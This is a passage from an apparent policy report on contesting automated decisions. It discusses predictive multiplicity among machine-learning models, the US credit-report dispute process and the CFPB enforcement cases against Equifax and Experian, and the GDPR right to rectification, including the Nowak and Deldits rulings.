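The second kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues accept concerns the model rather than the file. Developers make many choices when they train a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets its starting point. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

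Researchers usually count models as equally good if their error rates are close enough. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), for example, includes every model whose test error exceeds a reference model's by no more than a set tolerance. Freiesleben and colleagues require the models to come from the same selection process and meet the same performance standard. They also want the deployer to draw the models at random, without looking at the applicant's features. Otherwise either side could search for an odd model that happened to support its case.

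Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse her. If she should be approved, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if she should be refused, 30 are. Either way, a model drawn at random has an estimated chance of at least 0.3 of making the wrong decision about her. In general, this lower bound is the smaller of the two shares.

The figure is the chance that a randomly drawn model would be wrong about her, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. It also assumes that her recorded features are correct, so she can't simply add it to a complaint about a false record. And the bound can be low even when she seems to have an excellent complaint. If 95 of the 100 models would approve her and the lender uses one of the other five, the bound is only 0.05. A lender that reports multiplicity should therefore also report what the other models decided.

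How often a decision depends on the choice of model varies widely. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The choice of model changed the diagnosis for 1.2 percent of images in the most stable group and for 50 percent in the least stable, which classified breast ultrasounds. For some images, all the models in a group gave the same wrong diagnosis, so agreement between models doesn't prove that a decision is right.

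In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found less disagreement in data from Catalonia's prisons. They built 78 similarly accurate models to predict which prisoners would return to prison within five years of release, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models made the same prediction for nearly 70 percent of these people, and two models picked at random agreed 91 percent of the time. Most of the cases on which models disagreed were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that the models agreed so often partly because all had to meet extra conditions, such as similar error rates across groups.

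Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, which they call a "built-in appeal". Prisoners would get the benefit of the doubt without having to learn about the other models or argue about them. Compared with a single model of this type, the policy cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43 to 28 percent, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17 to 31 percent. Singh and Castillo defend this trade-off for punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the individual. The case is weaker for loans, because a bank that lent to everyone approved by any of 100 models would make many bad loans, some to people who would be worse off for borrowing.

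Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this kind of arbitrariness gives anyone grounds for complaint. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) says that if one model denies a loan and an equally accurate one would approve it, the applicant may have grounds to question the decision. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrary decisions are a moral concern only in special circumstances. Their main worry is that many organisations will use the same algorithm, or algorithms built on the same data, and so shut the same person out everywhere. Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, are more concerned about fields such as law and medicine, where people face a single high-stakes decision and have no equivalent alternative. A prisoner arbitrarily refused parole, for example, cannot apply to another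 parole board the way a loan applicant can apply to another lender.

Freiesleben and colleagues list multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. A 30-to-70 split among the models seems too weak to justify that on its own, because it shows that the models are unreliable about this applicant, not that she deserved approval. It is still a good reason for a person to review the case.

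### Evidence from outside the file

A decision can be wrong even when every recorded value is right and the model is as good as it could be, because the inputs left out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues call the missing facts "overruling evidence" if considering them would change the warranted decision. Suppose detection software flags a student's essay as machine-written. Her handwritten notes and her document's version history were not among its inputs, but a professor who sees them may rightly drop the accusation.

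For most people, evidence that the model doesn't include, such as a signed job offer, comes closest to showing that a decision was wrong about the true outcome, but it is also the hardest kind to use. A lender can rerun its model with a corrected debt, but it can't do the same with a job offer. The applicant has to explain why the offer raises her chance of repaying enough to change the decision, and the two sides end up negotiating.

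Freiesleben and colleagues support this kind of challenge with another theorem. They argue that if two models are each the best possible for the information they use, the one with more information will, on average, make no more normatively wrong decisions than the other. This holds at a threshold of 0.5 but can fail at others. For example, suppose a bank requires a repayment probability above 0.8, and 100 applicants each have a probability of 0.81. The bank lends to all of them, and 19 default. New evidence then divides them into 50 who are certain to repay and 50 with a probability of 0.62. The bank now refuses the second group, 31 of whom would have repaid, so its wrong decisions rise from 19 to 31.

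The bank is still better off, because a threshold of 0.8 makes sense if it counts a default as four times as bad as losing a good customer, and with that weighting its losses fall from 76 to 31. So more evidence reduces the expected loss from errors, as the decision-maker weighs them, though not always the number of errors. That is still a good reason for a deployer to accept new evidence, at least when reading it takes little effort.

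### Enough to reopen a case

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The person must therefore have evidence to present, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues consider a wrong refusal contestable even if nobody could ever show that it was wrong. Huang and Grote treat whether anyone should use the model at all as a separate question, and leave it largely to experts.

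Their definition is narrower, but they require only enough information to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the German applicant who would have done better by asking for more money has a strong case, because one of two nearly identical requests got the wrong answer and a reviewer can find out which. The applicant with 30 models in her favor probably has a case too. The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to, since Freiesleben and colleagues show only that explanations can't justify a reversal.

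In discrimination cases, a counterfactual may be enough by itself to justify overturning a decision. If an employer's system would have offered a man an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he can object that his race affected the decision, even if the prediction about him was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside ethical objections like this one, so their results don't count against it.

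The difficulty is choosing which counterfactual to test. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this combined effect, just as testing one wrong entry at a time missed the two errors in the loan file. Three protected characteristics give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

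They therefore want people to be able to make several queries of their own choosing, much like what-if access. The number would have to be limited, because with enough queries someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Many people also wouldn't know what to ask. Kyle Behm, whose case Huang and Grote discuss, applied for low-skill service jobs and was turned down by a hiring system that used personality tests. He knew he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised it could affect his test results. Huang and Grote suggest giving people like him a case worker who knows the model and the law, and they leave open how much of this cost a society should bear.

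Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are the wrong tool for plain errors in the data. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would help her only if it mentioned that ratio. The lender in the loan example could truthfully tell its applicant that she would have been approved with an income above $70,000, and she would learn nothing about the false debt. A lender that wanted to avoid a dispute could choose that explanation. Huang and Grote say the bank should just show Aisha her record, ask whether it is right, and rerun the application if it isn't.

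Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) pointed out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that a company may hold tens of thousands of items of data about a person, and that the GDPR's right to rectification doesn't oblige it to reveal which ones affected its decision. They argued that a counterfactual explanation, which identifies changes to the inputs that would have altered the decision, would show the person which items to check, but Lyons and colleagues doubted that it would provide enough information to contest a decision in court.

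Which advice is better depends mostly on the size of the file. Aisha can check a mortgage application with 30 entries in a few minutes, but she may still miss a mistake, despite Huang and Grote's claim that checking guarantees finding every error. Nobody can check 30,000 entries, so someone with a file that long needs a list of the entries that most affected the result, with their recorded values, and a way to see what happens when she corrects them.

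## How well does the US credit-report dispute system correct errors?

US credit reporting shows how a right to correct inputs works at scale, because Americans have had this right since the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Lenders use credit reports, and scores calculated from them, in most consumer credit decisions, and many employers and landlords check them too. Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, compile the reports from data sent by banks, card companies and debt collectors, which the industry calls furnishers.

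Two federal agencies enforce the Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran the main study of how accurate the reports are. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards people's complaints to the credit bureaus, which it can also examine and sue.

### One dispute from start to finish

Suppose a man owes $3,000 on a credit card, and the card company agrees to accept $1,800 as full settlement. He pays, but the company keeps reporting the debt as unpaid. A year later he applies for a car loan, and the lender refuses him because of his credit report.

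The lender must send him an adverse-action notice. The notice tells him that he can get a free copy of his report from the bureau that supplied it and dispute anything inaccurate, as FTC official Maneesha Mithal explained to a US Senate subcommittee in 2013. He could also have requested a free report once a year without being refused. The CFPB's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) estimates that as many as 44 million people a year obtained their files in 2010 and 2011, only about 1 million of them after a notice from a lender.

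He finds the card debt and disputes it on the bureau's website, attaching his settlement letter. The bureau must notify the card company within five business days and include all the relevant information he provided.

It does this through e-OSCAR, an online network that the three bureaus own together with a smaller one, Innovis. The network carries a one-page form with the man's identifying details, the account as the bureau now reports it, and a code for the type of dispute. According to the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), from its lawsuit against Experian, the company's website tells people who have settled a debt to choose "Account paid in full," then converts that choice into a general code for disputes about an account's status. Experian's staff use a separate code for settlements when disputes arrive by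 phone or mail. The card company couldn't tell from the general code that the man was claiming to have settled.

The letter would make his claim clear, but it may not arrive. In 2012, e-OSCAR could not transmit documents. It now can, but the CFPB alleges that Experian's staff sometimes fail to attach them.

Someone at the card company typically looks up the account in the company's own records and replies with a two-digit code, meaning that the entry is accurate or that the bureau should change or delete it. If nobody recorded the settlement, those records still show an unpaid debt, and the card company confirms the debt. The bureau usually follows the reply. In its *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, the CFPB found that this process was "almost entirely automated" and that furnishers had no way to explain what they had checked. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying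 the findings.

This procedure mostly tests whether two databases agree. It can catch a mistake introduced between the furnisher and the bureau, but a mistake in the furnisher's own records will usually go uncorrected. It also works badly when a bureau puts a stranger's debt in someone's file, as in the earlier example of the loan applicant with a common name. The account is real but belongs to someone else, and the CFPB warned in 2012 that furnishers were very likely to confirm such entries.

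The credit bureau has 30 days to investigate a dispute, or 45 if the consumer sends more relevant information during that time. If it can't verify the entry, it must delete it. In principle, this puts the burden of proof on the companies, whereas under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people who could not explain a discrepancy owed the money. In practice, the bureau usually treats an entry as verified if it matches the records of the company that supplied it, known as the furnisher. The deadline also helps consumers less often than it used to. According to industry figures, the share of disputes that ended in a deletion because the furnisher had not replied in time fell from 16 percent in 2002 to 4 percent in 2011.

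A credit bureau must send the consumer the result in writing within five business days of finishing its investigation of a dispute. Some of Equifax's letters said both that a disputed entry "has been verified as accurate" and that Equifax had deleted it. Between February 2022 and May 2023, about 250,000 people got letters saying that Equifax was still investigating their disputes when it had already finished.

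If the man wins and the bureau deletes the debt, the bureau may lawfully restore it only if the furnisher certifies that the entry is complete and accurate, and it must tell him within five business days of restoring it. But the card company may have sold the debt to a collector, which then reports it under its own name. The CFPB found that Equifax's software generally blocked a returning entry only if it matched the old one almost exactly, and it alleges that Experian's procedures stop only the original furnisher from reporting the debt again. The man would have to file a new dispute, and Equifax had no code for telling a furnisher that he had already won. Equifax also presumed that a third dispute about the same item within 90 days was frivolous unless it contained something new.

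As a last resort, he can sue. Two class-action settlements with Equifax in 2026 suggest how much people recover. Levine (2026), in *Equifax $30M Hard Inquiry Dispute Settlement*, reports that people who disputed a "hard inquiry", the mark left on a file when a lender checks it, could claim an estimated $100 to $400 each. The court's final approval hearing is set for December 10, 2026. The other settlement is for $100 million, and lawyers in the case call it the largest class settlement ever under the Act. According to Manins (2026), in *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*, it covers about 4 million people whose scores Equifax misreported in 2022 because of a coding error, or about $25 each before fees. The dispute procedure would have done little for many of them, because a person could read an accurate file without learning that Equifax had sent a lender the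 wrong score.

### How many reports are wrong?

Industry figures can overstate how often disputes correct errors. Over a 120-day period that the CFPB's 2012 paper dates to 2011, furnishers told the bureaus to change the data in 61 percent of disputes and delete it in 13 percent, and confirmed the original data in 22 percent. Many large furnishers update an account with its latest balance whenever a dispute arrives, whether or not they think the entry was wrong. If the man with the settled debt disputes a late-payment mark and the card company only updates his balance, the dispute still counts as a change.

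In 2003, Congress told the FTC to measure the accuracy of credit reports. For the main study, published in 2012, researchers recruited 1,001 people who resembled the general public in demographics and credit scores. With help from a trained associate, the participants checked 2,968 of their reports from the three credit bureaus for errors that might affect their credit standing. The researchers encouraged anyone who found an error to dispute it through the ordinary process. They then obtained new reports and, where a bureau had changed something, a new score.

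| Result | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a possible error that could matter | 262 | 26% |
| At least one bureau changed something | 206 | 21% |
| Credit score changed | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better credit-risk tier | about 50 | 5% |

People in the last row had probably faced higher interest rates, for example on car loans, because of the errors. The FTC also reported that scores changed by more than 25 points for about one participant in 20, and by more than 100 points for one in 250.

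The study's weakness is that it treated any change by a bureau as a confirmed error. This counts some routine balance updates as errors and leaves out real errors that a furnisher wrongly verified as accurate. It also misses most errors in people's favor, which they rarely dispute. The 5 percent figure is more useful than the 21 percent because trivial updates rarely move someone to a better tier, though an updated balance occasionally might. Each bureau had files on more than 200 million adults in 2012, so 5 percent would be about 10 million people.

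An industry-funded study from 2011 seems to contradict this. The Policy & Economic Research Council, working for the bureaus' trade association, had 2,338 people check their reports, and corrections raised the score by 25 points or more on only 0.93 percent of the reports. Part of the difference is that this study counted reports while the FTC counted people. If everyone has three reports and nobody has more than one with an error this large, 0.93 percent of reports would mean nearly 3 percent of people. The industry study's participants also had no one helping them find errors, and the CFPB later suggested that the study's design held down the number of disputes. In the same document, the CFPB cites a Consumer Reports survey in which 11 percent of people found errors in their account information, but it thinks this figure is probably too low because the survey over-represented groups that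 tend to have fewer errors.

In the FTC study, 206 of the 262 people who filed a dispute (79 percent) got at least one change. In 2015 the FTC published a follow-up survey of 121 participants who still had at least one unresolved dispute. Only 56 of the original 262 had got no change, so at least 65 of the 121 must have been among the 206 who got one. About a third or more of the people who got a change therefore still had another item in dispute.

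By the time of the follow-up, 37 of the 121 accepted that the disputed information was right. The other 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong. Of these, 38 planned to keep disputing it, 42 planned to give up, and four were undecided. The figures show only what people believed, so some of the 84 may have been mistaken, but giving up does not necessarily mean that a person was wrong.

In the follow-up, negative information reappeared after removal in only two cases, about 1 percent of the people whose reports had changed. Reinsertion may therefore be uncommon overall, even if it is a serious problem for people whose debts are sold from one collector to another.

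All of these people had a trained associate to help them find errors, and many knew they were part of a government study. Someone acting alone would probably do worse.

### Rebecca Sheppard's four attempts

The credit reports of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and her score fell by about 85 points. ProPublica (2026) reports that this put her plan to move with her disabled father to a more accessible home at risk.

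She disputed the loan with the bureaus twice. In June 2025 she complained through the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing her documents. In December she disputed it again by certified mail, enclosing a letter in which the loan's account manager confirmed that she was not responsible for the loan. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it did not believe the dispute had come from her. In January 2026 she sued all three bureaus.

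TransUnion did not comment on her case, but told ProPublica that it can't alter what a furnisher has reported unless the person sends enough documents and says clearly what to change. That rule is reasonable for a company that gets many false disputes, but Sheppard had a letter from the loan's manager, which is about the best evidence anyone could have. The bureaus could have settled the matter quickly by asking the manager whether the letter was real.

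An 85-point drop is unusual, since only about one person in 20 in the FTC study had a score change of 25 points or more. We can infer little from her case about how often disputes fail, but it shows that a dispute can fail repeatedly even for a financial professional with strong evidence. Sheppard said there was "no way in the world" she could qualify to buy the home with that debt on her file, so the loan was probably a decisive input.

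### Who pays for an investigation

The bureaus make their money by selling reports to lenders, employers, landlords and other businesses. The people in the files can't opt out or take their data to a more careful bureau. Many of the buyers are also furnishers, and in 2012 the ten largest furnishers supplied more than half of the accounts in the bureaus' files. When a bureau questions a large bank's reply to a dispute, it is challenging an important supplier, and possibly an important customer, on behalf of someone who pays it little or nothing.

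In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items. Assuming each worked 2,000 hours that year, they had an average of about 32 seconds per item. Software does much of the routine work, which let them spend longer on some items, but they could not have looked closely at more than a small fraction. TransUnion says it has added staff since, without saying how many.

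Bureaus have some commercial reason to care about accuracy, because lenders want reports that predict who will repay, and false debts lead lenders to turn away good customers. But a lender rarely learns that someone it refused would have repaid, so it can't easily tell which bureau's errors are losing it business. Most of the harm falls on the person the report describes, who has less say than anyone else over what the bureau spends on accuracy.

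Some furnishers have poor records to check disputes against. A debt may change hands several times, and the latest owner may never have received the original contract or the last statement. The annual dispute rate in 2011 was about 1.06 percent for collection accounts and 0.17 percent for credit-card accounts. Part of this gap exists because every collection account counts against the person, which gives them more reason to dispute it, whether or not it is accurate.

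### The cases against Equifax and Experian

In January 2025, Equifax, which was processing about 765,000 disputes a month, agreed to pay $15 million and change how it handled them. Besides the coding and reinsertion problems, the CFPB found that Equifax accepted only a narrow range of documents as proof and did not publish a list of them. It could reject a genuine letter for showing only part of an account number. Contrary to company policy, staff had not reviewed most documents that people sent through the website.

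Under the order, Equifax must improve its online dispute form, stop relying on faulty information from furnishers, and stop automatically dismissing repeated disputes. It had about a year to make many of the changes and must then keep to them for five years. As of June 2026, the docket on the CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* page listed nothing ending the order.

The CFPB sued Experian in the same month. Experian typically processes more than a million disputes a month, and the agency alleges that it routinely accepts furnishers' replies even when they make no sense. Some replies listed an overdue amount larger than the whole debt. Others showed a borrower first falling behind a month after paying off the loan. According to the CFPB, Experian sometimes used preset rules to edit such replies until they looked consistent, without asking the furnisher what had happened.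 The agency also says Experian took a furnisher's word when a cheap search of bankruptcy court records would have settled the question.

The first amended complaint alleged that Experian failed to forward more than 2 million disputes on time between January 2018 and October 2021. It also alleged that in 2019 and 2020 Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed accounts without finishing an investigation, and later put some of them back. Consumers whose accounts were deleted would have had good reason to think their disputes had succeeded, until the accounts reappeared.

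Experian calls the suit "completely without merit" and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. The allegations deserve some weight because the CFPB had examined the company's internal operations, starting in 2021, but no court has ruled on whether they are true. So far the two sides have mostly argued over whether the agency sued too late. According to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* case page, the court dismissed some claims in August 2025, let the agency amend them, and refused to dismiss the amended version in October. In December 2025 the agency challenged five of Experian's defences. In January 2026 the court struck out only one, which was based on the agency's delay, according to Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026). The two sides were still exchanging evidence as of July 2026.

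### What happened to complaints

People who can't get an error fixed can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and publishes data on how the company responded. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) records more than 5.6 million complaints about financial companies from January 2024 to June 2025, about 3.9 million of them against the three bureaus. Complaints about the bureaus had grown by almost 3,000 percent since January 2020. The agency attributes part of the increase to credit-repair firms and social-media advice, and says AI tools are adding to the problem.

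When a person complains to the CFPB about an error in a credit report, the agency asks both the person and the credit bureau whether the person had already disputed the error with the bureau. About 90 percent of people say yes, whichever bureau they are complaining about. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax agreed in only about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent, while Experian reported earlier disputes about as often as consumers did, or slightly more. Some people may falsely say yes, perhaps because they think it will help. But people can send one complaint to several bureaus in the same session, and it is hard to see why they would lie about Equifax and TransUnion but not Experian.

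Poor record-keeping is a more likely explanation, at least at Equifax. The CFPB found in its order that Equifax staff had to piece together past disputes from several systems. If a bureau can't find a person's earlier dispute, it can't tell that she is disputing again because the first investigation failed.

The replies are often standard text. The agency looked for replies identical or nearly identical to ones sent to other people, and separately categorized those used more than 1,000 times. Such a reply could be correct for a common problem, but it can't address a document that only one person sent. Companies have up to 60 days to answer a complaint, twice the usual limit for a dispute. Since early 2023, Experian had taken nearly the full 60 days and TransUnion about 40. By mid-2025, the average at all three companies was more than 50 days.

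ProPublica used the CFPB's data to calculate relief rates, the share of complaints that a company says it closed by giving the person something, usually a change to their credit report. Experian's rate fell from nearly 20 percent in 2024 to less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's had been fairly steady for several years but began to drop in the summer of 2025, and by October the company was giving relief about half as often as before. Equifax, the company under a consent order, had no similar fall.

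### Did relief fall because enforcement did?

The timing suggests that it did. In February 2025 a White House official, Russell Vought, took over the CFPB and ordered it to stop nearly all its work. The CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* says that it closed 76 percent of its supervisory actions and made its examinations much smaller. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) counts six credit-reporting cases that the agency dropped, leaving the Experian suit as an exception. ProPublica found that in July 2024 the CFPB had approved an action against TransUnion similar to the one against Equifax, but never brought it.

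Relief had also risen when enforcement was stronger. In 2022 the CFPB published a critical report on the bureaus and guidance on "shoddy investigation practices," and over the next few years the relief rate reached about ten times its 2020 level. The rise and fall together are better evidence that enforcement affects relief than the fall alone.

Another explanation, offered by the bureaus, is that many complaints are illegitimate and that credit-repair firms send in large numbers of them. A large increase in unfounded complaints would lower the relief rate even if a bureau handled genuine complaints exactly as before.

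A surge in false complaints can't explain most of Experian's drop. Suppose Experian had received 100,000 complaints in 2024 and given relief on 20,000. For 20,000 to be only 1 percent of complaints in 2025, it would have had to receive 2 million, with all of the additional 1.9 million unfounded. The CFPB also reports that the number of Experian complaints ending in relief fell, not just the percentage. And false complaints should have surged at Equifax too, yet Equifax's relief mostly kept up with its complaints.

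TransUnion's explanation is more plausible for its own smaller drop. The company says it now sends third-party complaints without enough documentation to an internal channel. Some people may still get help there, but the bureaus don't publish the results. Tighter filtering also catches people who filed their own complaints. The CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus' methods for identifying third parties were too broad, and Sheppard's postcard looks like an example. TransUnion's explanation is also compatible with weaker enforcement, because a company that no longer fears a penalty has less reason to avoid wrongly filtering people out.

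Experian doesn't fit a simple account of enforcement, because it had the steepest fall while the CFPB was suing it. A lawsuit about past conduct, with a judgment perhaps years away, may put less pressure on a company than an order with continuing duties. Or Experian may have changed its general policy on complaints. In a July 2025 comment letter, it argued that it should not have to respond to individual CFPB complaints at all, and the agency's report shows that it made more use of administrative responses, which don't address the substance of a complaint. In either case, the fall would reflect a choice by the company and would not show that its files had become more accurate.

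Equifax is only one company, and its order did not specifically mention CFPB complaints. It may have kept up its relief because of the order or for other reasons. The order also did not help Sheppard in June 2025, when Equifax confirmed her ex-husband's loan along with the others, though Equifax was still within its first year to make changes. The CFPB ended a separate order against TransUnion, over tenant background checks and credit reporting, on November 3, 2025, but this did not cause TransUnion's drop because the relief rate had begun to fall before then.

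Weaker enforcement therefore probably explains a good part of the fall, though three companies are too few to say how much. The number of errors that went uncorrected as a result is harder to estimate, because companies choose which complaints to label as relief, and a bureau can raise its relief rate by deleting true debts as well as false ones. Equifax sometimes deleted accounts whether or not the furnisher had confirmed them. Nobody has checked a sample of these complaints against the original loan documents, so the relief rate is better evidence of how hard the bureaus tried to satisfy people than of how often they got the facts right.

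Outsiders now have less information about how credit bureaus handle disputes. Early in 2026 the CFPB added three notices to its website, warning people that companies may ignore their complaint if they have not first disputed the problem directly with the credit bureau. The agency had previously said that companies can't reliably verify whether someone has done so. *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that in August the agency announced it would stop publishing what people write in their complaints because it considered these accounts one-sided and unrepresentative. Both criticisms are fair, but a published complaint was often the only public record of what a person had told a credit bureau before it replied that the debt was hers.

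## What does the GDPR right to rectification achieve in practice?

The US dispute procedure covers only credit reports and similar files, whereas the GDPR's right to rectification, in effect since May 2018, covers personal data held by almost any organisation, from a payment company to a refugee office. *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024) found only three rulings by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), that dealt explicitly with the right. All three were about the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced.

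### From request to correction

If the earlier loan applicant, whose file included a stranger's debts, had a bank in Germany, Article 5 of the GDPR would require the bank to keep accurate data about her. The bank would also have to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay, whether or not she complained. According to Häuselmann and Custers, the word "reasonable" arguably lets the bank consider cost.

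Article 16 lets her demand that the bank replace the false figure. It also lets her complete a record that is true but leaves out something important, if necessary with a supplementary statement. *Data subject rights in the era of AI* (Silva Gomes, 2025) gives the example of a file that shows someone faced legal proceedings over a debt but omits that the debt turned out to be someone else's.

Under Article 12, the bank must make it easy for her to ask and must answer within a month. It can take up to two more months if her request is complex, provided it tells her why within the first month. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell her she can complain to a regulator or go to court.

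When a loan applicant disputes the accuracy of a figure the bank holds about her, Article 18 lets her restrict the bank's use of it while the bank checks her claim. The bank may still store the figure but needs her consent for any other use, with a few exceptions such as legal claims. The restriction could help her more than the correction, because without it the bank could refuse the loan over a figure it was still checking. But she has to ask for the restriction, and the bank can put off its decision.

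A US credit bureau has to delete an entry it can't verify, but Article 16 of the GDPR has no such rule. *Rights to Rectification, Erasure and Restriction of Processing*, from the consultancy DATUREX, reproduces a Berlin state law that replaces correction with restriction when nobody can establish whether the data are accurate. The disputed entry then stays on file but can't be used for most purposes.

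Once the bank has corrected the figure, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it gave the old one to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the applicant asks, the bank must also tell her who they were. But none of these articles requires the bank to reconsider the loan it refused. Whether it must do so depends on separate rules, including Article 22 on automated decisions.

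### Accurate for what purpose?

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, unsuccessfully challenged a failed exam result, then in May 2010 asked the accountancy institute for all the data it held about him. It sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection commissioner refused to investigate because he thought a script wasn't personal data. More than seven years later, the CJEU held in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, and that the rights of access and rectification could apply to them.

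Nowak couldn't use rectification to improve his answers, though. An exam is meant to measure what a candidate knows at the time, and wrong answers are accurate evidence of that. The CJEU said the data would be inaccurate if, for example, the institute mixed up two candidates' scripts or lost part of one, or if a comment didn't reflect what the examiner thought.

The right to rectification does little about bad judgment. Suppose the GDPR had applied to Glenn Rodríguez's parole assessment, where question 19 asked about notable disciplinary issues. If the evaluator had ticked "yes" by mistake, the answer would have been inaccurate. But if the evaluator sincerely believed that Rodríguez had such issues, the form accurately recorded that opinion, however unreasonable it was. Rodríguez could reply that the form was meant to measure his conduct, not the evaluator's opinion of it. The result would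 then depend on which purpose a court accepted.

An Iranian refugee, called VP in the court papers, had such a dispute in Hungary. VP obtained refugee status there in 2014 with medical certificates stating that VP was born female and had a male gender identity. The asylum authority recorded VP as female anyway. In 2022 it refused to change the entry because VP had not provided proof of gender reassignment surgery.

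VP sued, and the Budapest court referred the case, known as Deldits, to the CJEU, which ruled in March 2025. The CJEU's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), explains that if the authority collected the entry to identify VP, which the Hungarian court had to check, the entry would appear to refer to VP's lived gender identity. VP might have to provide "relevant and sufficient evidence" that the authority could reasonably ask for, but a state may never demand proof of surgery, and a medical certificate may be enough. VP had provided such certificates eight years before the authority turned down the request.

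Hungary has no procedure for legally recognising a transgender person's identity. The judgment excerpts in *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), published by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), show that the CJEU did not accept this as a reason to limit the right to rectification.

Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, has since refused a similar request about a different register. *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register* (Szabó, 2026) describes a woman who asked officials to change "male" to "female" in the national register of personal data and addresses. The Kúria reasoned that this register takes its entry from the birth register, which records sex at birth, so the entry was accurate for what it recorded. Szabó advised the woman's lawyer and wrote before the decision was public. He argues that officials use the register to identify people today, so only a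 current entry is accurate.

Szabó's argument fits Deldits better, because the CJEU considered why an authority collects data, not where it copied them from. But the Kúria's ruling shows that an organisation can defend a disputed entry by describing its purpose narrowly. The loan applicant's bank might say that its file only records what a credit bureau reported, and that the bureau did report the stranger's debt. That defence should fail, since the bank collects the report to judge whether she can repay.

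### Who has to prove it?

An organisation must be able to show that it follows the accuracy principle. Yet according to Häuselmann and Custers, a person who demands a correction has to prove that the data are wrong. They conclude from Dutch, German and European human rights cases, among others, that the person needs "objectively verifiable" evidence for the new value. The later Deldits judgment appears to set a milder test, requiring only evidence that the person can reasonably be expected to have.

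Silva Gomes also cites the opinion of the advocate general, a court adviser, in Deldits that people don't have to show that an error harmed them. The loan applicant could therefore have her file corrected without proving that the stranger's debt was a decisive input. This makes rectification much easier to claim than the reversal of a decision, but less useful to someone who has already been refused.

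### Why inferences are harder to correct

A birth certificate can settle someone's date of birth, but no similar document can settle whether they are a "high credit risk." PANELFIT's *Right to Rectification*, guidance for researchers, says that the right "only deals with objective and factual data," which would exclude such inferences. Häuselmann and Custers disagree, because Article 16 covers any inaccurate personal data and the EU Court of Justice treated opinions and assessments as personal data in *Nowak*. Their reading fits the text better. But even if courts agree with them, a person still has to show that the inference is wrong.

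Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 30 percent chance of default. If the lender refuses her, she can't show that she would have repaid, and even a repaid loan wouldn't prove the estimate wrong. Häuselmann and Custers call this the verifiability problem.

The legal scholars Matsumi and Solove argue that a prediction nobody can verify isn't inaccurate, and that the real issue is whether it is fair. Häuselmann and Custers reply that accuracy depends on purpose, so a prediction that is neither true nor false could still be too inaccurate to use for lending. They admit that the law doesn't yet specify how accurate such a prediction must be.

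The applicant is in a stronger position if the prediction rests on information she can disprove, such as a stranger's debt recorded as hers. The UK kept the GDPR's main rules after Brexit. Under a UK provision reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service, a regulator that orders an organisation to correct false data can also order it to correct or erase opinions that appear to be based on that data.

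Emotions cause a different difficulty, which Häuselmann and Custers call the objectivity problem. Suppose an insurer's software listens to a customer's phone call and labels her angry when she was frightened. Only she knows what she felt, but her word isn't objectively verifiable evidence. The software may not be very reliable either. Häuselmann and Custers cite a test in which eight commercial programs that read emotions from faces were 48 to 62 percent accurate.

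Deldits may make this problem a little easier. People also know their gender identity through introspection, and the CJEU accepted that a medical certificate could be sufficient evidence of it. But gender identity usually lasts long enough for a doctor to ask about it, whereas no doctor can certify how someone felt during a phone call months earlier.

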